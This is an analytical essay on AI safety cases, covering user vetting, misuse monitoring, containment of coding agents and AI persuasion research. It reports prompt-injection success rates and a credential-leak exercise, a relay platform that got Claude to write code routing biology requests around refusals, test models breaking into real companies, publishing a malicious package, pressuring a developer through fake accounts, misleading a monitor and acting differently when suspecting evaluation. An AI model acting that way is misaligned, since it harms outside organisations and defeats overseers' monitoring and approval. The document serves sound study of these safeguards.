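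Let *m* be the chance that vetting admits an attacker, *j*₀ the chance of a successful jailbreak before the change and *j*₁ the chance afterwards. If every attacker applies, the tier lowers expected harm when

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *j*₁ < *j*₀

With *m* at 5% and *j*₁ at 1%, the tier reduces risk only if the old filter let through more than about 6% of attackers. If the old filter was stricter than that, the tier adds risk, and only the benefit to honest users can justify it.

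In the example of the developer with a strict filter, adding a tier would help about one more attacker for every 20,000 professionals it serves, while opening the full model to everyone would help one more for every 1,000. The tier is probably worth adding for most security work, because 20,000 defenders can fix many flaws and most attackers do limited damage. It could do far more harm than good if the one attacker were able to start a pandemic, so a 5% admission rate for attackers that is tolerable in cybersecurity may be far too high in biology. This is a good reason for biology tiers to admit only organisations and to review them slowly.

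The 5% also has to hold for an attacker who applies repeatedly. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, an attacker would more likely than not get in by the fourteenth, after about three months. Real attempts are not independent, since a second application with the same passport should usually fail for the same reason. But an attacker with many stolen identities would come closer to independence, so the developer should measure *m* against that kind of attacker too.

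### Stolen accounts, insiders and resale

An attacker who can't pass the check may steal the account of someone who has. Account theft is an old problem, and developers have good remedies for it. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key and disables password logins on their accounts, so a criminal who tricks a user into visiting a fake login page gets nothing useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from a network address that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen API key is useless from elsewhere. These measures don't help if the criminal controls a logged-in user's computer.

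Insiders are harder to stop. If about 200 Glasswing partners each filled their 25 places in Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have the most permissive version of Mythos. Background checks find people with a criminal record, but they can't predict who will later take a bribe. Anthropic tries to limit the damage. In its two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and most participants must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An insider at a testing firm already has attack tools and professional skills, so the model may help that person less than it would help an outsider. This argument is reasonable for ordinary attacks but weaker for flaws that only the newest models can find.

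A company could pass the checks, build a chatbot on Mythos and sell it to anyone, which would undo the vetting. Both developers therefore limit approval to internal use by default. Anthropic makes two exceptions, each requiring separate permission. In a managed service, the approved company's own staff run the model, and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A constrained product does one defensive job automatically, and its users cannot give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model freely. OpenAI bans customer-facing use under Daybreak and directs companies that want it to a separate partner programme.

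These rules preserve the argument only if the intermediary catches misuse by its own customers. For example, a dishonest customer could hire a security firm to test a network that the customer doesn't own. Security firms faced that risk before AI, and they usually protect themselves by requiring written authorisation from the network's owner.

### Who is left out

Credential checks favour people who already have credentials. Independent researchers can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but not the tiers that allow exploit development, even though some of them write exploits for a living to prove that a flaw is real. The gap is wider in biology, where GPT-Rosalind is available only to organisations and academic labs, and its academic plan accepts only US universities. Daybreak is not available in every region, and in September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

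Some of this exclusion follows from the argument itself, because developers find it harder to check a lone researcher who has no employer, client or background check, and often have fewer reliable records for someone in a distant country. But nationality and employment are crude substitutes for intent, and some of the harm from excluding people falls on defenders. A hospital in a country outside the programme runs much the same software as one inside it and faces the same criminals, while an attacker in that country may be able to use another model.

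The developers' best reply is that defenders without access can still benefit from the results. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic has also put Mythos into Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches, and set up a $35 million fund in credits for securing open-source software. These measures help an ordinary hospital a lot, but they do less for an independent researcher who wants to explore a new class of flaw, because that work requires unrestricted use of the model.

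Applicants also have few ways to challenge a mistake. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some secrecy is justified because explaining the checks would help attackers prepare, but an honest person among the 2% whom the hypothetical vetting process rejects would not know what to correct. An appeal to a human reviewer would help that person without revealing the checks to everyone.

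### Who controls admission

The company deciding who may use a model also profits from selling it. It could cite safety to justify reserving its best product for large customers or giving its partners a lead over their rivals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview months before most other security companies, including many of their competitors, could apply for a Mythos model.

Anthropic can answer that it was racing to fix flaws before other models found them, and that companies whose products protect many customers were sensible places to start. Its prices also give little sign that it is using scarcity to charge more. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. Favouritism is still possible, and outsiders could judge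 better if the companies published how many applicants they accept and reject, by size and country.

Government involvement raises a different worry, that applicants could be rejected for political reasons. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access and helped design the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic was also coordinating with it on admitting foreign partners to Mythos 5.1, after the government had restricted Mythos 5 earlier in the summer. There are good reasons to involve a government, which knows things about hostile groups that a company cannot find out and can often tell whether an applicant really runs part of the power grid. But the same government conducts its own cyber operations and has disputes with foreign companies and domestic critics, and an applicant rejected for political reasons might have no way to prove it.

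Government agencies in OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Vetting agencies as ordinary applicants limits their special treatment as users, but it does not settle how much say they should have over other applicants.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and public institutions might eventually be the best place to run large security projects of this kind. If that body also decided which users to admit, it could publish its criteria and hear appeals without having a product to sell. To choose well, it would need access to some government intelligence and enough independence to admit applicants the government would rather keep out.

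## Monitoring use after the fact

A verified customer can still misuse a model, and so can a member of the public who gets past a classifier. Developers therefore also monitor use by searching stored records for signs of misuse and acting against the accounts responsible. A classifier has to work before the user gets an answer, usually from a single conversation, while monitoring happens later and can use evidence from thousands of conversations at once. A false alarm in monitoring also does less harm, because the honest user already has the answer, so the developer can flag far more activity than it would be willing to block, as long as its staff can check the flags before banning anyone.

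The developer can then argue that even if someone gets harmful help, it will step in before they do much damage. The argument has three premises:

1. Misuse leaves a pattern in the records.
2. The developer notices the pattern before the harm is complete.
3. Acting on the account stops the rest of the harm.

### Which harms leave time to act

Suppose a campaign does its harm evenly over *T* days. The developer has a chance *q* of noticing it, does so after *D* days, and then prevents a share *s* of the harm still to come. If *D* is less than *T*, the share of the total harm that monitoring prevents is, on average,

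*q* × *s* × (1 − *D*/*T*)

If *D* is longer than *T*, monitoring prevents nothing. In a hypothetical fraud that would run for 100 days, if the developer has an 80% chance of noticing it after 20 days and then prevents three-quarters of the remaining harm, monitoring prevents about 48% of the total harm on average.

Monitoring suits fraud because scammers have to keep talking to their victims, often for weeks, and they use the model throughout. It also suits long intrusions into computer networks. The argument fails for a single answer that the user can save and use offline, such as a working exploit, because the user still has the answer after being banned.

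Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

A user trying to make a biological weapon might need months or years of laboratory work after getting the model's help. That leaves plenty of time to act, but banning the user would do little if they already had what they needed from the model. The developer would have to tell someone who can investigate the laboratory.

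### From stored requests to a ban

Monitoring starts with stored requests and answers, because some attacks are visible only across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. Hundreds of versions from the same customer are hard to explain innocently, even if each one fails and means little by itself. Stored records also help against attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. An Iranian malware developer spread such work across free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into smaller sessions.

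Investigators then have to link accounts that belong to the same operation. They can use technical traces such as shared network addresses or hosting. Anthropic used shared hosting to connect about 70 apparently independent news sites to one account, which it traced to a French advertising agency.

Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and human reviewers work out what it means. A Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps had Claude play fictional people, while telling customers that everyone on the apps was real. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the deception. To recognize it, a reviewer needed to know how the company advertised and charged for the apps.

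Some investigations begin with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp for the company's investigation of a Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenaries.

When investigators confirm misuse, the developer bans the accounts and may warn victims, other companies and the authorities. It can also use the case to train classifiers and write new detection rules. Late detection can therefore still protect future victims if later attackers do something similar.

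### How late the bans came

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

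Anthropic eventually detected the attackers through their sustained activity, which supports the first premise. But by then they had already stolen data from some victims. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. There were signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not end an intruder's access to a victim's network. Anthropic's warning probably helped those victims more than the ban did. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

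Later cases give a better idea of how much can happen first:

| Operation | What is known about timing | What had already happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group using a victim's stolen API key | About three weeks of use | Broke into a French retail chain and probed another company | Anthropic |
| Lone activist attacking European political groups | A month on stolen keys | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and copied 12–26 GB of databases | Anthropic |
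| Fake dating apps | At least two weeks of activity | Fictional people talked to at least 25,000 users | Anthropic |
| Fake news sites | Set up in mid-2025, stopped in December or later | Published at least 8,913 articles, mostly with little response | Anthropic |
| Cambodian scams | No dates given | May have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars | OpenAI |

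In all these cases the developer acted after the operation had reached its targets, so monitoring could at most have protected later victims. Monitoring will often be too slow to protect the first victims, because attacks that use AI can be very quick. Another break-in linked to the same extortion gang went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

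The influence campaigns did less damage, but early detection may not be the reason. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that OpenAI banned after their material had appeared on social media. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, perhaps because the campaigns were bad at attracting an audience.

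In one case, Google researchers found an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and planned to use it widely. They believe the attacker developed the exploit with AI, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented its widespread use.

Banned users can also return through other accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, a Chinese company it accused of copying Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Stolen keys are a different problem because the account belongs to an innocent customer. The lone activist switched between stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Cancelling a stolen key stops its use, but the thief can look for another.

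### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Claude helped with much of the work, although an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), presented the cases as misuse that Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

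The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military research institute, aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform hid their requests by using a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep requests or answers.

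Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days, and the platform began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected these requests, because the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it. The first two premises held reasonably well in this case, but the third did not.

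In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic took several weeks to discover this, but thinks the researcher gained little in that time because its classifiers had confined the work to older, weaker models.

The third case involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus. A review the next day would have come too late to prevent the draft, but long before any experiments the grant might fund.

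The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, and the classifiers let most of the work through by design. Anthropic banned these users for evading its regional restrictions, so the bans are not evidence that monitoring can recognise dangerous biology. One researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That could be a warning sign, but a scientist might also do it to protect unpublished work.

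Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted access, with stored data to help identify misuse. This seems right, since a developer can use monitoring to find projects that deserve attention but often cannot establish from it what a project is for.

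### The cases nobody caught

Threat reports leave out attackers nobody noticed. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to show the attackers' techniques, so the sample excludes attackers Anthropic missed and banned ones who left little evidence.

If a developer catches 100 misuse campaigns in a year, the total may have been 110 or 10,000. If it catches 200 the next year, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. The September report describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work, or that Anthropic missed the people who got past them.

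Tips from outside can give a rough estimate of how much misuse a developer misses. Suppose outsiders uncover 20 campaigns and the developer had already found 12 of them. If the outsiders' cases are typical, the developer catches about 60%. They probably aren't typical, because scams have victims who complain and propaganda has to appear in public, while a careful biologist may attract no attention. A developer could also hire testers to run realistic campaigns on ordinary accounts, then measure how many its monitoring finds and how quickly. It could use the results to estimate *q* and *D*, at least for the kinds of misuse the testers thought to imitate.

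Some misuse is also hard to detect because no single company has all the records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models for different stages of their work. Companies can share information about the attackers they find, but only after noticing something suspicious.

### Thirty days of records

Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic did not store their requests or answers. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this practice for its most capable models and began keeping traffic to those models for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. Consumer plans were not affected because Anthropic already kept records of consumer traffic.

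Anthropic promised not to use the retained business data to train new models or for any purpose other than safety. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

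The 30-day limit also restricts what monitoring can find. If an attacker sends one suspicious request every two months and none is serious enough to trigger a flag, Anthropic will delete each one before the next arrives. Keeping requests longer would help investigators but expose more of honest customers' data.

Many customers accepted the reason for the rule but could not easily comply with it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses may have to notify their own customers and change their contracts if they let another company store their data. In regulated industries, rules also limit who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A bank or law firm might employ trained staff who were allowed to review a suspicious conversation when Anthropic's reviewers were not.

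### Keeping the records with the customer

OpenAI used the dispute to distinguish itself from its competitor. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system was meant to let businesses use OpenAI's most advanced models without OpenAI keeping their data. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, which stay either on the customer's own systems or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company learns only the type and severity of a problem. It can act on that information, and a customer who thinks it is wrong can choose to share the conversation.

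On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores its requests and answers in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details.
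3. If they find something, the customer gets an alert.
4. The customer's own staff investigate and decide what to do.

The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no requests or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case", a term unrelated to the safety cases that developers write. The system protects customers from curious or careless people at Anthropic, but software still has to analyze every conversation.

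The arrangement also means that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has a security team, but at a smaller company an alert could wait for days, which would make *D* longer even if the software worked quickly.

Anthropic also allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention until the new system was ready. During that time, it did not have the stored records for those customers that it had described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may have judged these customers unlikely to be attackers, but it also had a commercial reason to compromise. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's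 revenue.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a key stolen from a bank, or a bank employee misuses the model, the bank has a strong reason to act on the alert, and it knows better than Anthropic what its staff should be doing. The system would be much less useful if the customer were the attacker, since the alert would go to the people causing the harm. OpenAI's design works better in that case because OpenAI also gets a signal and can close the account. Anthropic therefore has to be careful about which organisations it accepts and who uses Claude through them. Even after the bans in May, users of the platform behind the chikungunya project kept reaching Claude through business partners that had zero data retention.

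## Limiting what a code-running agent can reach

Monitoring mostly looks for customers with bad intentions, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software) can do serious damage while working for an honest customer. It can delete a database because it misread a request, for example, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to delete one. Customers pay for agents because they act without someone checking every step, so a developer can't solve the problem by limiting them to giving advice.

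Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* traces harm from agents to three sources. The user may ask for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. An outsider may plant instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). The agent may also do something nobody asked for because it helps finish the task. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid.

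Classifiers and vetting target malicious users and do much less to stop instructions planted in the content an agent reads. In a test by Gray Swan, planted instructions worked on Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker had 100 tries and could adapt. An attacker can also plant instructions on one public page that thousands of agents read. At a 0.1% success rate, they would work on about ten of every 10,000 agents.

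### The containment argument

A developer can leave an agent's abilities intact and argue that the agent's surroundings limit the damage it could do. The expected harm from a task is roughly *p* × *d*, where *p* is the chance that the agent goes wrong and *d* is the damage if it does. Better training lowers *p*, but *d* grows as customers give agents more access. Containment caps *d*, the damage that Anthropic calls the blast radius.

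Suppose a company's agent does 50,000 tasks a year and fails once in 10,000, so the company can expect five failures a year. Those failures are a nuisance if each one wastes a day of a programmer's time, but they could ruin the company if each one erases the customer records.

The argument has three premises:

1. The boundary is where the developer thinks it is, and the agent cannot cross it.
2. The worst the agent can do inside the boundary is tolerable.
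3. The agent still has enough access to be useful.

This argument is attractive because it hardly depends on what causes a failure. An agent that never has a password cannot leak it, whether the failure starts with the user, an attacker or the model. But containment does little against a malicious user who controls the computer and can give the agent more access, so a developer still needs other safeguards against people who want to misuse a model's security skills.

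### What each restriction costs

The usual starting point is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's code runs. In Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code on the company's servers, in a temporary workspace with no access to the user's files. This is very safe, but Claude can't work directly on a project stored on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains only the folders the user has chosen. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure there made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside. The isolation also prevents the customer's security software from monitoring what happens in the virtual machine.

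Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires, such as permission to read a database but not change it. But someone has to predict what the task will require, and the agent gets stuck if they guess wrong. Short-lived credentials are logins that soon expire, so a stolen one quickly becomes useless. However, they can interrupt a long job, and they don't prevent damage the agent does before they expire.

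Network limits let the agent contact only approved destinations. They can stop it from sending data to an attacker, but they can also stop it from looking up documentation or downloading software. In a 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little reason to find it suspicious, and only limits on files and network access would have reliably prevented the leak. Data can also leak through an approved destination. An outside researcher showed that files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic has since closed that route.

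The developer can also require a person to approve risky actions. Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests. Most of these were probably fine, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. Adding a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Anthropic later built an automatic approver, which wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps. It makes sense to save human approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending money, although an agent working overnight may then have to wait until morning.

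### Fixing an online shop

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the fault and release the corrected version. The agent needs several permissions, and each allows a different kind of damage:

| Permission | Why the agent needs it | Damage it allows | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and complaints | To find the fault | Leaking passwords left in the code, obeying planted instructions | Remove passwords and customers' details first |
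| Change the code | To write the fix | Deleting work, adding a security flaw | Edit a separate copy |
| Run tests | To check the fix | Damaging any system the tests connect to | Use a sandbox with invented orders |
| Download software | To build the shop's program | Installing something malicious, sending data out | Allow only a company-run store of checked software |
| Release to the live shop | To put the fix into use | Taking the shop offline, publishing a harmful version | Require a person's approval and a login that expires in 15 minutes |
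| Change the live database | To refund double charges | Erasing or altering customers' orders | Have a person make the refunds |

Suppose one of the complaints contains a planted instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent has the programmer's own login, it can open the live database and send the list. With the safer permissions, the agent has no login for that database and cannot contact the address.

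The attack could still succeed through the fix itself, because the sandbox limits the agent only while it is working on the fix. If the agent adds a line that leaks customer data and the reviewer misses it, that line will run in the live shop with all the access the shop has.

The safer permissions also make the agent less useful. Without access to real orders, it cannot reproduce a fault that appears only with them. If it finishes a fix at 3 a.m., the shop keeps charging customers twice until someone approves the release.

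### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four such incidents. In each, a model was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

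Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. An internal research model got into one outside system and stopped when it identified the system as real.

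In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible. It tried to end the exercise eight times, but another configuration error kept the exercise running. It then broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated party.

The test environment was wrongly assumed to be isolated. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if it had been. Telling the agent in the prompt that it had no internet access did not block that access. An automatic check that tried to reach an outside address, and cancelled the test if it connected, would probably have caught the error.

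Anthropic was also slow to find out, and missed the fourth incident, from January, when it first searched its records. It had announced the other three on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and traced them to the environment of Irregular, an outside testing firm. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure as from an earlier one by OpenAI. OpenAI's test agent had escaped a sandbox and entered the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face. McKerchar saw this mainly as a failure of containment and argued that long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

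Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 paid more attention to permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the user's instructions forbade it. Customers should therefore tell an agent which systems it may touch, but they also need a boundary that holds if the agent ignores those instructions.

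Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's incident in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, as was then its normal practice, rather than through a configuration error. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the agent can deceive the approver.

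The same problem can affect automated monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic has since added monitors that can stop a test while it is running, and these reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents.

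### How newer models did

Anthropic has since tested how willing its models are to overstep. The figures for the deliberately weakened sandbox come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and the others from Anthropic's September assessment:

| Share of runs in which the model... | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
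|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did something severely harmful in a simulated version of the incidents | 82% | 31% | 33% | – | – |
| tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary programming work | 59% | 15% | 0% | – | – |
| used logins or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% | – | – | 3.3% | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, and changes in training may explain some of it. Anthropic had tried exercises that reward a model for stopping when something legitimately blocks its task, but left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. Customers value an agent that keeps trying, but the same persistence can lead it to attack something it should leave alone.

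These percentages are not failure rates for everyday work, because in the simulated incidents the task had no permitted solution and an automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the tests can't show what they would do if they believed the targets were real. The test with the weakened sandbox measures whether a model will use a gap, but doesn't measure whether a properly built sandbox has any.

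The models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had already disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of training or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

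Evidence from real work avoids some of these problems. In internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model overstepped its limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, always to finish the user's task. Even that low rate would allow up to 100 cases in a million responses, so restricting what the agent can reach matters even for a well-behaved model.

### When customers set the boundary

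A developer can test a sandbox that runs on its own servers. But many agents work inside the customer's systems, where the customer chooses which folders, logins and network connections the agent can use. The developer can then promise only that the damage cannot exceed a certain amount if the sandbox works and the agent has only certain permissions. It cannot know whether a customer's "test" database contains real orders, or whether the login for releasing software also opens the payroll system.

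Strict default settings help because many customers will never change them. Cowork lets a company's administrators restrict which folders employees can share with the agent, so that one careless employee can't expose everything. But every connection to another service lets the agent reach more, and a service that was safe when the customer approved it may later become unsafe.

A safety case for general release therefore has to assume that some customers will set the boundary badly, and show that the remaining safeguards are adequate in those cases. The 2026 incidents suggest that there could be many such customers, since a firm that specialises in security testing supplied the environment that Anthropic wrongly believed was isolated.

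## Persuasion, where harmful and ordinary use look alike

A sandbox limits what an agent can do to computers, but a model can also do harm just by talking to people. It might persuade a pensioner to send money to a thief, or thousands of voters to believe a false story about a candidate. Charities, shops and public health campaigns pay for much the same ability to persuade.

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Deception means giving them a false belief, whether through a false statement or a misleading true one. Manipulation is harder to define, but it usually means influencing people in a way that bypasses their judgement, for instance by exploiting fear or loneliness. A doctor who tells a smoker the real risks is persuading, and one who invents a test result is deceiving. A doctor who waits until the week of a parent's funeral to bring up those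 risks is arguably manipulating, even if every word is true. Usage varies, though, and *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly enough to include deception.

### Why the usual safeguards struggle

Classifiers struggle with persuasion because harmful and ordinary uses often differ only in the user's purpose, which is the third degree of inseparability. A real landlord and a fake one may send the same message asking for a deposit.

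Data filtering and user vetting don't work much better. A developer who wants to remove virology knowledge can filter out virology papers, but no comparable body of text teaches persuasion. A model persuades by knowing a subject, explaining it clearly and answering objections, which is also how it tutors a student. Vetting works poorly because persuaders have no shared profession or certificates to check, as penetration testers do. Nearly everyone sometimes needs to persuade a landlord, a customer or a voter.

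Political harm can also be small for each person but large in total. A voter who changes their mind after a misleading conversation has little to report and may never learn that it was misleading, but enough such voters can decide a close election.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for a set position, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote.

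Making models larger helped less than training them differently. Ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, then sent the participant that reply. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Personalising the arguments never added more than 1 point.

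Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more convincing.

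Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who had practice at persuading and could win up to £1,000 for doing it well:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
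| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

The limits on speed and length cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. After these results, a developer can hardly argue that its models are too weak to persuade people in text.

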